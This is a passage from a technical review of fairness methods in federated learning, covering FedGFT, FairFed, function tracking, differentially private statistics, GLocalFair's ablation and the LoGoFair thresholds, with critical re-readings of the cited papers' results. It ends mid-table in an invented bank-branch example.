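*Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* tested FedGFT with ten clients on Adult, COMPAS and CelebA. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs, and the model predicts whether the person in each one is smiling. The sensitive attribute was race for Adult and sex for the other two. The Dirichlet split used both group and label. The table gives the equal opportunity gap in percentage points, averaged over 20 runs.

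| Dataset | Alpha | FedAvg | Local reweighting | FairFed | FedGFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Adult | 5 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Adult | 100 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| COMPAS | 0.5 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
| COMPAS | 5 | 6.6 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| COMPAS | 100 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| CelebA | 0.5 | 7.5 | 1.3 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| CelebA | 5 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
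| CelebA | 100 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 0.3 |

FedGFT had the smallest gap throughout on Adult and COMPAS and lost little accuracy. On Adult at alpha 0.5, its accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 79.8% for FedAvg.

FairFed's accuracy in that setting was only 67.9%, with a reported standard error of 19.1 points. That must be a standard deviation, because a standard error of 19.1 over 20 runs would imply a standard deviation of 85 points, which is impossible for percentages. The spread still suggests that some runs failed badly. A model that gives nearly everyone the same prediction has almost no gap, so FairFed's gap of 1.8 may not be a real success.

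On CelebA, local reweighting beat FedGFT at every alpha. Their fairness gaps differed only slightly, but local reweighting was also 1.1 to 3.0 points more accurate and needs nothing from the server. For demographic parity, however, local reweighting left a gap of about 14 points, while FedGFT cut it to between 5 and 8. Whether clients need population statistics can therefore depend on the fairness measure, even with the same data and model.

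On Adult at alpha 100, the clients are nearly identical, so each client's own statistics are almost as good as the population's. Yet local reweighting nearly doubled the equal opportunity gap, from 3.3 to 6.5, while FedGFT almost removed it. Heterogeneity can't explain this difference. Local reweighting makes group and label independent, which is closer to demographic parity than to equal opportunity, and it reduced the demographic parity gap from 4.7 to 2.9. FedGFT penalises whichever measure the experimenter chooses. Much of its advantage may come from this rather than from the server's statistics, but the experiment did not test clients penalising the same measure locally.

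It is also unclear whether FairFed ran with the local debiasing its rule needs, because the paper's pseudo-code has clients run "any bias mitigation algorithm" without naming one. At alpha 100, FairFed's weights should hardly differ from FedAvg's, so its results should resemble those of whatever local method the clients used. On Adult and COMPAS, they look like local reweighting. On CelebA, they look like plain FedAvg, with a gap of 5.8 compared with 0.2 for local reweighting, so the clients there probably weren't using effective debiasing. The weights also follow the rule from FairFed's first draft.

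FedGFT can handle clients that have only one group. In a COMPAS test with such clients, it cut the equal opportunity gap to 2.2 points with 62.5% accuracy, compared with 6.7 points and 65.7% for FedAvg with mixed clients. A stronger penalty cut the gap to 0.5 points, but accuracy fell to 53%, about what a constant prediction would give. With mixed clients, FedGFT reached a gap of 0.4 points at 65% accuracy. The trade-off is worse with single-group clients, probably because each client's penalty pushes all its predictions in one direction, and the server then averages models that were pushed in opposite directions.

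### The same constraint, local and global

*Fair Federated Learning via Bounded Group Loss* (Hu, Wu and Smith, 2022) provides a fairer comparison of local and global constraints. Its method caps each group's average loss instead of requiring equal losses across groups. The server keeps a multiplier for each group and raises it while that group's loss, pooled across clients, is above the cap. Clients add the group losses, weighted by these multipliers, to their own loss. On census data, local constraints alone gave higher error and worse fairness than the global constraint.

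If the ordinary loss is convex, so that any local minimum is also a global one, capping groups' losses keeps the problem convex, whereas forcing those losses to be equal may not. This let Hu and colleagues prove how closely the trained model meets the caps. But two groups can both be under the cap and still have different losses.

### Function tracking

Rychener and colleagues extended the idea in 2025 to penalties that are harder to split into client terms. FedGFT replaces decisions with predicted probabilities, so for demographic parity it equalises the groups' average scores. Groups with equal average scores can still have different approval rates, as in the earlier example where half of group A=0 scored 1, half scored 0 and everyone in group A=1 scored 0.5. FedGFT's penalty would be zero there.

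Function tracking compares the whole distributions of scores. In its experiments, the penalty is based on the energy distance:

$$2\,\mathbb{E}|U-V| - \mathbb{E}|U-U'| - \mathbb{E}|V-V'|$$

Here $U$ and $U'$ are the scores of two randomly chosen people in group A=0, and $V$ and $V'$ are the same for group A=1. The distance is zero only if both groups have the same score distribution. In the example it is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the penalty detects the problem.

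The formula compares pairs of people who may be at different clients. At the start of each round, the server therefore collects a small random sample of the current model's scores from each group and sends it to the clients. Each client compares its own people's scores with the sample, which stands in for the rest of the population. The client also needs each group's total size across all clients to weight its own people correctly.

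At the start of a round, this gives the right gradient for the global penalty on average. The gradient becomes biased as the client trains, because its model moves away from the one that produced the sample. A new sample in the next round prevents the bias from building up. Rychener and colleagues prove that the method converges at a rate similar to FedAvg's.

Their experiments include a baseline that the FedGFT tests lack, in which clients apply the same penalty to their own data. They also ran FairFed with that local penalty to provide the debiasing it needs. In the simulation where the favoured group alternated between clients, function tracking removed the global gap and stayed accurate, much like pooled training. FairFed had problems similar to those of the local penalty, probably because it relied on that penalty.

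The results on real data were closer. On crime statistics for 1,994 American communities, with states as clients, function tracking beat the local penalty but only matched FairFed. On the COMPAS criminal records, where local penalties sharply reduced accuracy below a demographic parity gap of 0.1, function tracking matched pooled training down to a gap of about 0.05. Under stronger penalties, it became both less accurate and less fair, which Rychener and colleagues attribute to noise from the small samples. FedFB also reached small gaps on COMPAS, but it lost accuracy, and changing its settings didn't control how much.

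### What the statistics disclose

All of these methods reveal something about groups that FedAvg would not:

| Method | Before training | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Global reweighting | Counts by group and label | Nothing extra |
| FedFB | Counts by group and label | Losses by group and label |
| FedGFT | Counts by group | Contributions to the gap |
| Function tracking | Counts by group | Sampled scores from each group |

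For the first three, the server needs only totals, so secure aggregation can hide each client's figures. But it doesn't hide the totals, and a client that learns a total can subtract its own share. If two branches have 100 people from group A=0 in total, the branch with 70 can work out that the other has 30. With many clients, subtraction reveals only the combined figure for the others. Function tracking needs individual scores, typically 50 or 100 from each group, so a sum isn't enough.

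A variant of FedFB rounds each statistic to 10 bits, which limits how much information a client sends. The paper reports that this variant still works well, but rounding doesn't guarantee individuals' privacy.

Differential privacy does give such a guarantee. It requires enough random noise that changing one person's record multiplies the probability of any output by at most $e^\varepsilon$, sometimes with a small allowance $\delta$ for exceptions. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy and more noise. Abay and colleagues tested several values of $\varepsilon$ for global reweighting. They divided the Adult dataset evenly among eight clients and used sex as the sensitive attribute. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs.

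| $\varepsilon$ | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| 0.8 | −0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 ± 0.09 | 0.14 ± 0.26 |
| 0.2 | −0.05 ± 0.05 | 0.04 ± 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 0.20 ± 0.17 |

They conclude that the method works down to an $\varepsilon$ of 0.4, but the results are erratic, with a larger equal opportunity gap at 0.4 than at 0.2. Noise in the counts probably doesn't explain this. With the usual Laplace noise, each total across eight clients would have a standard deviation of about $4/\varepsilon$, which is 10 people at 0.4. The smallest total, women earning over $50,000, is around 1,400, so the weights would change by less than 1%. At 0.01 the noise would be about 400 people, enough to distort the weights badly. For clients of this size, it seems possible to protect one exchange of group counts without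 changing the weights much. FedFB and FedGFT send new statistics repeatedly, so they need more noise for the same overall privacy guarantee.

Rychener and colleagues show that adding noise to the scores shared in function tracking amounts to using a different measure of distance between the groups. With a Gaussian measure and Gaussian noise, the new measure is wider, so it blurs fine differences but still compares the groups. This noise protects only the scores, so the model updates need their own.

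### The cost of differential privacy

Xue and Yu (2026) work out how much this protection reduces accuracy in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*. In their method, clients send noisy statistics once, and the server uses them to estimate how likely each person is to have a positive label. It then chooses a separate threshold for each group to keep the demographic parity gap within a limit.

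To find the thresholds, the server needs the number of people in each group who score above any given value. Asking for each number separately would require a lot of noise. Clients instead send noisy counts for a tree of intervals, where each interval splits in half at the next level. One person affects only one count per level, and the server can add the counts from a few intervals to get the number above any threshold.

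Xue and Yu prove that the gap exceeds the limit by at most a small amount, which shrinks as the clients get more data. They also bound the extra error compared with the best classifier that meets the limit. For $n$ data points divided equally among $K$ clients, with three features and the theorem's smoothness parameters set to 1, their measure of extra error is at most of the order of

$$n^{-2/5} + \left(\frac{n^2\varepsilon^2}{K}\right)^{-1/4} + n^{-1} + \left(\frac{n^2\varepsilon^2}{K}\right)^{-1}$$

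leaving out constants and logarithms. The terms are the error of learning from limited data, the cost of privacy in that learning, the cost of estimating the fair thresholds, and the cost of privacy in estimating them. The last two disappear if the best unrestricted classifier already meets the limit.

With 7,200 data points, five clients and an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the second term is about 0.018 and the last is about one ten-millionth. The constants could change these figures, but the difference suggests that protecting the group statistics has a far smaller effect than protecting the rest of the model. The number of clients appears only in the privacy terms, because every client must add its own noise. Increasing the number of clients from one to five raises the second term by half.

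In simulations, spreading 7,200 data points over more clients increased the error. When each client brought 2,000 new data points, going from four clients to six reduced the error. Xue and Yu also tested Adult and a law school dataset, but with all the data in one place, so those results don't show how dividing real data affects the error.

The theory assumes that every client's data come from the same distribution, which is when clients least need population statistics. Xue and Yu leave the case where distributions differ across clients to future work.

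## GLocalFair: local constraints and clustered aggregation, tested apart and together

Unlike FedFB and FedGFT, GLocalFair has a client part and a server part that can each run alone. Meerza, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested each part separately, both together, and a FedAvg baseline, the four conditions needed to judge whether one part is enough.

In GLocalFair, clients limit how much the model's error rates differ between groups. The server estimates how biased each client's update is and favours the ones that look fairer. This is meant to improve both local and global fairness without asking clients how many people they have in each group.

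### Limits on error rates

Each client minimises its usual loss while keeping two error rates similar across groups. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with a positive label whom the model rejects, or one minus the true positive rate. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with a negative label whom it accepts. For every group $a$, both rates must stay close to the client's overall rates:

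$$|\mathrm{FNR}_a - \mathrm{FNR}| < \tau_{\mathrm{FNR}}, \qquad |\mathrm{FPR}_a - \mathrm{FPR}| < \tau_{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Suppose the lender from the earlier table is a client with limits of 0.10 for false negatives and 0.08 for false positives, the values Meerza and colleagues chose for two of their three datasets.

| | Group A=0 | Group A=1 | Overall | Largest distance from overall | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
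| False negative rate | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The model breaks the limit on false negatives but meets the one on false positives.

These limits apply to each group's distance from the overall rate, so the gap between two groups can be larger than the limit. If both groups have the same number of people with positive labels, their false negative rates can differ by almost 0.20 while each stays within 0.10 of the overall rate. The allowed gap shrinks when one group is small, because the overall rate is then close to the larger group's rate. If a group has 10% of the positive labels, the largest gap allowed is about 0.11.

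A client can set a tighter limit on whichever error matters more to it. For example, a hospital that screens for tumours may worry most about missed cases. Clients can also set limits for more than one sensitive attribute, such as both sex and age.

### Training as a game

To enforce the limits, the client adds a penalty for each one to its loss:

$$L(\theta) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i(\theta)$$

Here $g_i$ is the amount by which the model exceeds limit $i$, and it is negative when the model meets the limit. The penalty weight $\lambda_i$ can't be negative. Training is a game in which one player changes the model to make this total smaller and the other changes the penalty weights to make it larger. At each step:

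1. The client adjusts the model to reduce the loss plus the penalties.
2. It raises the penalty weight for each limit that the model still breaks, and lowers the weight for each limit that it meets.

In the lender's case, the excess for false negatives is 0.02. With a step size of 0.5, the penalty weight for false negatives rises by 0.01 per step, and it keeps rising until the model meets the limit. The weight for false positives stays at zero.

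As in FedGFT, the client uses a smooth approximation of the rates to adjust the model but the true rates to adjust the penalty weights. The two players therefore have slightly different objectives. This makes the game non-zero-sum, which is how the supplement describes it, although the main text calls it zero-sum.

Meerza and colleagues prove that this kind of training gets close to the lowest loss possible under the smooth limits and nearly meets the true ones. The proof assumes that the loss and the smooth limits are convex, which they aren't for the deep networks in their image experiments. It also covers only one client's training, so it doesn't guarantee that the averaged model will meet any client's limits.

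### Measuring bias without group data

The server estimates bias with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is zero if everyone has the same income and close to one if one person has nearly everything. GLocalFair applies it to the parameters of each client's model. For $w$ parameters $W_1, \dots, W_w$ with mean $\bar W$, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{a}\sum_{b} |W_a - W_b|}{2 w^2\, \bar W}$$

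Four parameters of 1, 1, 1 and 1 have a Gini coefficient of 0, and parameters of 0, 0, 0 and 4 have a Gini coefficient of 0.75. Meerza and colleagues observed that biased models often rely on a few dominant parameters, which gives them a high coefficient.

The Gini coefficient is usually applied to incomes, which are rarely negative. Network parameters often are, and their mean can be close to zero. Under the published formula, parameters of −1 and 1.2 have a coefficient of 5.5, while −1 and 0.8 have a coefficient of −4.5. The experiments presumably used absolute values, although the paper doesn't mention it.

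Trivedi and colleagues describe the coefficient as measuring inequality in the model's predictions across groups, but GLocalFair doesn't calculate it from predictions. Inequality in predictions would be a more direct measure of bias. GLocalFair's coefficient can't show which group is at a disadvantage, or whether the bias concerns sex or age.

GLocalFair avoids one privacy risk because the server needs no group counts. However, the server does need each client's individual upload, which rules out secure aggregation and creates another privacy risk.

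### How the clusters get their weights

The server sorts the uploads into clusters with similar Gini coefficients. Within each cluster, it averages them by amount of data, as in FedAvg. It then multiplies each cluster's average by

$$e^{-\gamma \bar G_i}$$

where $\bar G_i$ is the cluster's mean coefficient and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the server favours low coefficients. Finally, it adds up the results and applies them to the global model.

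Suppose six clients have equal amounts of data. Four are in a cluster with a mean coefficient of 0.3, and the other two are in a cluster with a mean of 0.6. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the value Meerza and colleagues used, the multipliers are 0.84 and 0.70. They add up to 1.53, so the published formula would move the model about one and a half times as far as an average would. The experiments may have rescaled the multipliers to add up to one, which would give these weights:

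| | Low-Gini cluster (four clients) | High-Gini cluster (two clients) |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight under FedAvg | 67% | 33% |
| Total weight under GLocalFair | 54% | 46% |
| Weight per client under GLocalFair | 14% | 23% |

The clients that look more biased have gained influence, because a cluster's weight doesn't depend on how many clients it contains. With two clusters and coefficients between 0 and 1, the low-Gini cluster gets between 50% and 65% of the weight. The rule therefore reduces the influence of high-Gini clients only if they have a large enough share of the data.

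Meerza and colleagues state that the rule is the same as FedAvg when $\gamma = 0$. In general, that is true only if there is a single cluster. With several clusters, each would have the same weight regardless of how much data its clients had.

### Why the server's signal depends on the clients

The link between uneven parameters and bias against a demographic group is not obvious. Meerza and colleagues explain it mainly through the clients' constraints. A biased model violates these constraints, so the penalty weights grow and force large changes in some of the parameters, which makes the distribution of parameters more uneven.

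To support this, the paper plots each client's Gini coefficient against its equalized odds gap after 15 and 150 rounds of training on the celebrity photo dataset CelebA. Clients with larger gaps had higher coefficients, and both measures had fallen by round 150. The paper calls the correlation strong but gives no figure for it. All these clients trained under the constraints, so the plots don't show whether the Gini coefficient would also indicate bias in training without them.

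By the same explanation, a client that started out very biased and had to change its model a lot may have uneven parameters even if the correction worked. The server could then give less weight to the clients that have corrected the most bias, whereas FairFed is designed to rely on clients whose training corrects bias.

If the Gini coefficient indicates bias only because of the local constraints, the server-side part of the method should do badly without them. The ablation tests this by removing one part of the method at a time.

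### The ablation on CelebA

Meerza and colleagues trained a deep network on the same smiling task used in the FedGFT tests. They randomly divided about 180,000 training photographs among 100 clients, keeping all of each celebrity's photographs at one client. About 30% of the clients took part in each of the 150 rounds. The limits were 0.10 for false negatives and 0.08 for false positives.

The table shows the equalized odds gap between women and men. The last column is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst clients. The FedAvg row comes from the paper's main comparison.

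| Method | Global gap | Mean local gap | Accuracy | Accuracy spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.45 | 0.43 | 83.0% | 13.5 points |
| Client constraints only | 0.15 | 0.21 | 81.6% | 13.1 points |
| Server clustering only | 0.13 | 0.25 | 77.9% | 8.9 points |
| Both | 0.09 | 0.17 | 79.2% | 9.5 points |

The original global gap was 0.45. Local constraints alone cut it by 0.30, clustering alone cut it by 0.32, and the two together cut it by 0.36. The joint reduction is far smaller than the sum of the separate reductions, 0.62, but that sum was impossible to reach because it exceeds the original gap.

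A better benchmark is the gap that would remain if each part removed the same proportion of it with or without the other. The constraints alone left a third of the gap and clustering alone left 29%, so together they would leave about 10%, or 0.04. The actual gap was 0.09, so the two parts seem to remove much of the same bias.

The local gap shows a similar pattern. As one would expect, the client-side constraints reduced it more than clustering did, by 0.22 compared with 0.18, and the two together reduced it by 0.26. For demographic parity, adding clustering to the constraints lowered the mean local gap only from 0.22 to 0.21.

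The parts differ more in their effect on accuracy. The constraints reduced it by 1.4 points and clustering by 5.1. Adding the constraints to clustering made the model fairer and raised its accuracy by 1.3 points, which is a good reason to constrain clients when the server already uses clustering. Adding clustering to the constraints reduced the global gap by another 0.06 and made accuracy more equal across clients, but lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how small the gap has to be.

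Meerza and colleagues conclude that the two parts complement each other. The figures support this in that the combination had the smallest gaps. But each part alone removed about two thirds or more of the global gap, so the figures don't show that either fails without the other.

### What the ablation leaves open

The random split favours the client-side constraints. All the clients have roughly the same mix of people, so removing the local gaps should also remove most of the global one, as the bound in *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* implies. With FedAvg, the local and global gaps were almost the same. The ablation therefore doesn't cover clients with different mixes of groups, the case where server-side intervention is most needed.

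The success of clustering alone is harder to explain. If the clients are alike, their uploads should have similar biases, and weighting them differently shouldn't change much. Weighting by the Gini coefficient may favor fairer uploads even without the constraints. But the gap may also have narrowed because each cluster gets a similar weight regardless of its size, or because the multipliers don't add up to one, which makes the model updates larger. Accuracy also dropped to 77.9%, so clustering changed training in other ways too.

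A version with random clusters would help separate these explanations. A similar control changed how Trivedi and colleagues interpreted a result for Fairis, their server rule that gives fairer clients more weight. On German Credit with ten clients, Fairis reduced the equal opportunity gap from 0.144 to 0.112. Giving every client the same weight, without any fairness measure, produced exactly the same result, so the whole improvement came from ignoring how much data each client had.

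The ablation also covers only one dataset and has no error bars for repeated runs. The local gaps have standard deviations of about 0.2 across clients, so a mean over 100 clients has a standard error of about 0.02. This standard error measures only variation between clients, so it doesn't show how much the results would change if the experiment were repeated.

Each client tested on only about 360 photographs, which inflates the local gaps. If a model had a true positive rate of 80% for both sexes, and smiling women and smiling men each made up a quarter of the photographs, chance alone would produce an average absolute gap of about 0.05.

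### The comparison with FairFed and FedFB

Meerza and colleagues also compared the full method with FairFed and FedFB on CelebA, Adult and UTK Faces. UTK Faces has over 20,000 photographs, and they trained a model on it to predict whether people are under 40. The table gives the global gap between women and men.

| Method | CelebA: gap | CelebA: accuracy | Adult: gap | Adult: accuracy | UTK Faces: gap | UTK Faces: accuracy |
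|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.45 | 83.0% | 0.30 | 83.8% | 0.41 | 87.0% |
| FairFed | 0.16 | 78.6% | 0.12 | 77.5% | 0.18 | 85.1% |
| FedFB | 0.21 | 79.1% | 0.10 | 79.0% | 0.23 | 85.3% |
| GLocalFair | 0.09 | 79.2% | 0.08 | 81.2% | 0.09 | 86.4% |

GLocalFair had the smallest gap on every dataset and was at least as accurate as the other two fairness methods. Its mean local gaps were also the smallest. On CelebA, its mean local gap was 0.17, compared with 0.29 for FedFB and 0.33 for FairFed. The paper's text reports 0.15 for GLocalFair and a 48% improvement over FedFB, but the improvement calculated from its table is 41%.

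On CelebA, the clients' constraints with ordinary FedAvg were enough to beat both FairFed and FedFB, with a global gap of 0.15, a mean local gap of 0.21 and an accuracy of 81.6%. GLocalFair's lead over those two methods on this dataset is therefore not evidence that both of its parts are necessary.

FairFed may also have been at a disadvantage, because the GLocalFair paper describes FairFed's server weights but doesn't mention any debiasing at the clients, which was important in FairFed's own partial-adoption test. In another way, the comparison favored FairFed. It handles only one binary attribute at a time, so Meerza and colleagues ran it separately for each attribute, while GLocalFair had to handle both at once.

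The amount of unfairness before any intervention also varies widely between papers. For the same smiling task, *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* found an equal opportunity gap between the sexes of only 0.06 to 0.08 with FedAvg, while Meerza and colleagues found an equalized odds gap of 0.45. The papers used different measures, models and numbers of clients, but a difference this large makes it risky to assume that GLocalFair would bring similar improvements elsewhere. Salazar and colleagues recommend using the same models, training settings, number of rounds and fairness measures across experiments, which would make such differences easier to explain.

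### Uneven groups

Another experiment made the mix of groups differ between clients. A parameter called alpha again controls the split, although Meerza and colleagues used a power-law distribution instead of a Dirichlet one. On CelebA, the equalized odds gap was:

| Alpha | FedAvg | FairFed | FedFB | GLocalFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
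| 100 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Meerza and colleagues call their method immune to heterogeneity and attribute this to the clustering. The gap stayed small, but it was 38% larger at alpha 0.1 than at alpha 100, compared with 47% larger for FairFed. They tested only the full method in this comparison. Running each part alone at alpha 0.1 would be a much better test of whether clients with different groups need help from the server and whether clustering provides it.

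### Sensitivity to the settings

GLocalFair's good results on CelebA depend on a narrow choice of limits:

| Limit on FPR | Limit on FNR | Global gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 67.3% |
| 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 79.1% |
| 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 76.9% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 78.2% |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 74.9% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 74.3% |

When Meerza and colleagues tightened the limit on false negatives from 0.10 to 0.08, training became unstable. The gap rose to 0.55, worse than FedAvg without any fairness step, and accuracy fell to 67.3%. They also report that with any false positive limit below 0.08, the model gave every photograph the same prediction, which meets all the limits but makes the model useless.

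Small samples may be part of the problem. Each client set aside about 180 photographs to check its constraints, or about 45 for each combination of sex and label if evenly spread. An error rate of 15% measured on 45 photographs has a standard error of about 0.05, which is large compared with a limit of 0.08. Hospitals or banks with small datasets would have the same difficulty, and would need to choose the limits carefully without pooling their data.

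Accuracy also fell unexpectedly, from 79.1% to 74.3%, as the false positive limit rose from 0.08 to 0.20. A looser limit should give the model more freedom to be accurate, yet 74.3% is lower than the 77.9% for clustering without any constraints. If unexplained changes of several points are normal, the differences of one or two points in the ablation may not mean much.

Some passages describe the limits as caps on the error rates themselves rather than on differences between groups, and one experiment seems to fit that description better. With only false positives limited, about 95% of the model's positive predictions were correct, but it found only 75% of the actual positives. Limiting only false negatives raised the share it found to about 90%. There is no obvious reason for a limit on group differences to shift the overall balance of errors this way, so it isn't entirely clear what the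 clients were constraining.

The server's setting matters a great deal too:

| $\gamma$ | Global gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 82.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 80.6% |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 79.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 78.9% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the ablation, where the gap was 0.15 with the clients' constraints and plain FedAvg. Meerza and colleagues treat FedAvg as the case $\gamma = 0$, so a low value should give a similar result, yet at $\gamma = 0.2$ the gap was 0.41. Either clustering with a low $\gamma$ undid most of what the constraints had achieved, or the two experiments differed in some way that the paper doesn't mention. If the gap was 0.41 because the constraints contributed little, then nearly all of the improvement in fairness came from the server.

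The large effect of $\gamma$ is also surprising, because with two clusters and rescaled weights, raising it from 0.2 to 0.6 raises the low-Gini cluster's maximum weight only from 55% to 65%. Without rescaling, $\gamma$ also changes the size of each step, so the experiment doesn't isolate the preference for fairer clusters.

### Missing labels and missing groups

The paper's formula for the equalized odds gap leaves out the true label. As printed, it is

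$$|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)|$$

which is the demographic parity gap. The results suggest that this is a misprint. Meerza and colleagues also report the largest distance between any group's positive rate and the overall positive rate. The overall rate lies between the rates of the two groups, so this distance can't exceed the gap between them. On Adult, however, FedAvg had a distance of 0.35, while the supposed equalized odds gaps were 0.30 for sex and 0.32 for race. The printed formula can't produce these figures unless the distance also covers combined groups, such as non-white women. The experiments probably did use the true labels, but the paper doesn't explain how they combined the differences in true and false positive rates.

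A bigger problem is that the paper's description of the Adult clients conflicts with its results. Each of the four clients held data on only one group: white men, non-white men, white women or non-white women. None could therefore calculate a local gap between women and men, yet the paper reports a mean local gap of 0.11 for sex, with a standard deviation of 0.05. FairFed would have had to use its accuracy fallback for all four.

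The constraints would have had no effect either, because when a client has only one group, that group's error rates are the client's overall rates, and the model always meets the limits. The penalty weights would stay at zero, and the usual explanation for the Gini coefficient would no longer apply. Given the reported local gaps, the clients, or the data used to test them, probably differed from the paper's description. If the description is correct, GLocalFair's improvement on Adult, from a global gap of 0.30 to 0.08, came entirely from the server, which would be striking evidence for server-side intervention alone.

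### Later tests of separate parts

Later papers have done little to settle these questions. In August 2026, Trivedi and colleagues listed GLocalFair among the methods closest to their own but didn't re-implement it because its published setting was different. *FedFACT* and *LoGoFair* (2025) both aim for local and global fairness, but neither uses GLocalFair as a baseline. *FedPF* (2025) uses a similar game between a model and its penalty weights at each client, and its server combines the clients' penalised objectives. This similarity shows continuing interest in the design but doesn't test GLocalFair's results.

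The closest later ablation is in *CoRe-Fed* (2026), which tests client-side training alone, server-side weighting alone, and both together. The client part makes clients' internal representations of the data more alike, and the server part weights clients by their contribution. With only the client part, dominant clients had too much influence, and the model was less accurate and less fair than with both parts. With only the server part, fairness improved slightly but accuracy fell. These results support combining the two sides more clearly than GLocalFair's ablation does. However, *CoRe-Fed* measures fairness between clients and between their representations, so its results may not apply to demographic groups.

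*Toward Fair Federated Learning under Demographic Disparities and Data Imbalance* (2025) measures demographic gaps on clinical data. It tests a fairness penalty and oversampling, which makes examples from underrepresented groups appear more often in training. The table includes the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the model ranks patients, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Demographic parity gap | False positive rate gap | Area under the curve |
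|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.174 | 0.180 | 0.885 |
| Fairness penalty only | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.851 |
| Oversampling only | 0.161 | 0.148 | 0.874 |

The penalty improved demographic parity more than oversampling did, but oversampling reduced the gap in false positive rates just as well and lowered accuracy less. The paper reports that combining them improved every fairness measure. But both steps change how the model trains rather than how the server averages, so two interventions can complement each other without one being client-side and the other server-side.

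*FedGA* (2025) also uses a Gini coefficient, but to measure how unequal accuracy is across clients. In its ablation, starting the fairness step after an initial phase of ordinary training gave more equal accuracy than starting it in the first round, with similar or better overall accuracy. GLocalFair applies its constraints and clustering from the start, when the Gini coefficients may reflect incomplete training more than bias.

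Duan and colleagues reduced the global gap on the health insurance data by 67.7% with local limits alone, which supports GLocalFair's finding that local fairness can produce much of the improvement in global fairness. But the server also calculated the decision rates for the local limits, so their experiments separate the effects of local and global fairness goals without showing how much the clients and server each contributed.

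## FedFACT and LoGoFair: setting limits on local and global bias together

GLocalFair limits error rates at each client but doesn't limit the global gap. Two methods from 2025, LoGoFair and FedFACT, minimize errors while keeping every local gap and the global gap within chosen limits. Duan and colleagues solved a similar problem with a linear program, while LoGoFair and FedFACT derive a formula for the best decisions. LoGoFair applies it to a trained model, and FedFACT has one version for use during training and another for use afterwards.

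### Thresholds by group and client

Let $\eta$ be the probability that a person has a positive label, given their features, group and client. Let $p_a$ be group $a$'s share of all people, and $p_{a,k}$ the share of all people who are in group $a$ at client $k$. For demographic parity, the argument in *LoGoFair* comes down to four steps:

1. Approving someone is an error with probability $1-\eta$, and rejecting them is an error with probability $\eta$. Approval therefore avoids $2\eta-1$ errors on average. Without fairness limits, the best rule is to approve anyone with $\eta \ge 0.5$.
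2. Each approval also changes the gaps, and it changes them more if the group is small. The effect on the global gap is proportional to $1/p_a$, and the effect on client $k$'s local gap is proportional to $1/p_{a,k}$.
3. Each limit gets a price, $\lambda$ for the global one and $\mu_k$ for client $k$'s. If the model favours group A=1, approving someone from that group incurs a charge, and approving someone from group A=0 earns a credit.
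4. The best rule approves a person if the errors avoided are worth at least the charge.

The thresholds are therefore

$$\eta \ge \frac12 + \frac{\lambda}{2p_1} + \frac{\mu_k}{2p_{1,k}} \quad \text{for } A=1, \qquad \eta \ge \frac12 - \frac{\lambda}{2p_0} - \frac{\mu_k}{2p_{0,k}} \quad \text{for } A=0$$

A limit's multiplier is zero if the limit makes no difference, and negative if the correction must go the other way. The rule above follows from the paper's general theorem, but the version in the paper's appendix omits the factor of one half and uses the same sign for both groups.

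The right prices minimise a convex function:

$$\sum_{a,k} p_{a,k}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; 2\eta - 1 - s_{a,k})\big] + \delta\,|\lambda| + \sum_k \delta_k\,|\mu_k|$$

Here $s_{a,k}$ is the penalty for approving someone in group $a$ at client $k$ (negative if it is a bonus), $\delta$ is the global limit and $\delta_k$ is client $k$'s local limit. Everything in this function except $\lambda$ belongs to a single client, so the work is easy to divide among clients.

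### What the clients and the server do

LoGoFair starts from a model that the clients have trained with FedAvg or another method. The clients first supply counts of each group, which secure aggregation can hide. They then adjust the model's scores so that they match actual probabilities, and set aside some data for choosing thresholds. In each round:

1. The server sends out the current $\lambda$.
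2. Each client takes several gradient steps on its own part of the function, adjusting its $\mu_k$ and its copy of $\lambda$.
3. It sends back only the change in $\lambda$. Its $\mu_k$ never leaves the client.
4. The server adds up the changes to get the new $\lambda$.

For demographic parity, transmitting $\lambda$ takes only two numbers, one for each direction of the gap. In the paper's tests, accuracy and the gaps settled within ten rounds. The server coordinates fairness across the population without changing the model, and each client uses the shared $\lambda$ to set its own thresholds.

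### Two branches under three sets of limits

In an invented example of how the thresholds move, two bank branches have 100 applicants each, and their models give accurate probabilities of repayment. Within each group at each branch, these probabilities are spread evenly over a range.

| | Branch 1, A=0 | Branch 1, A=1 | Branch 2, A=0 | Branch 2, A=1 |
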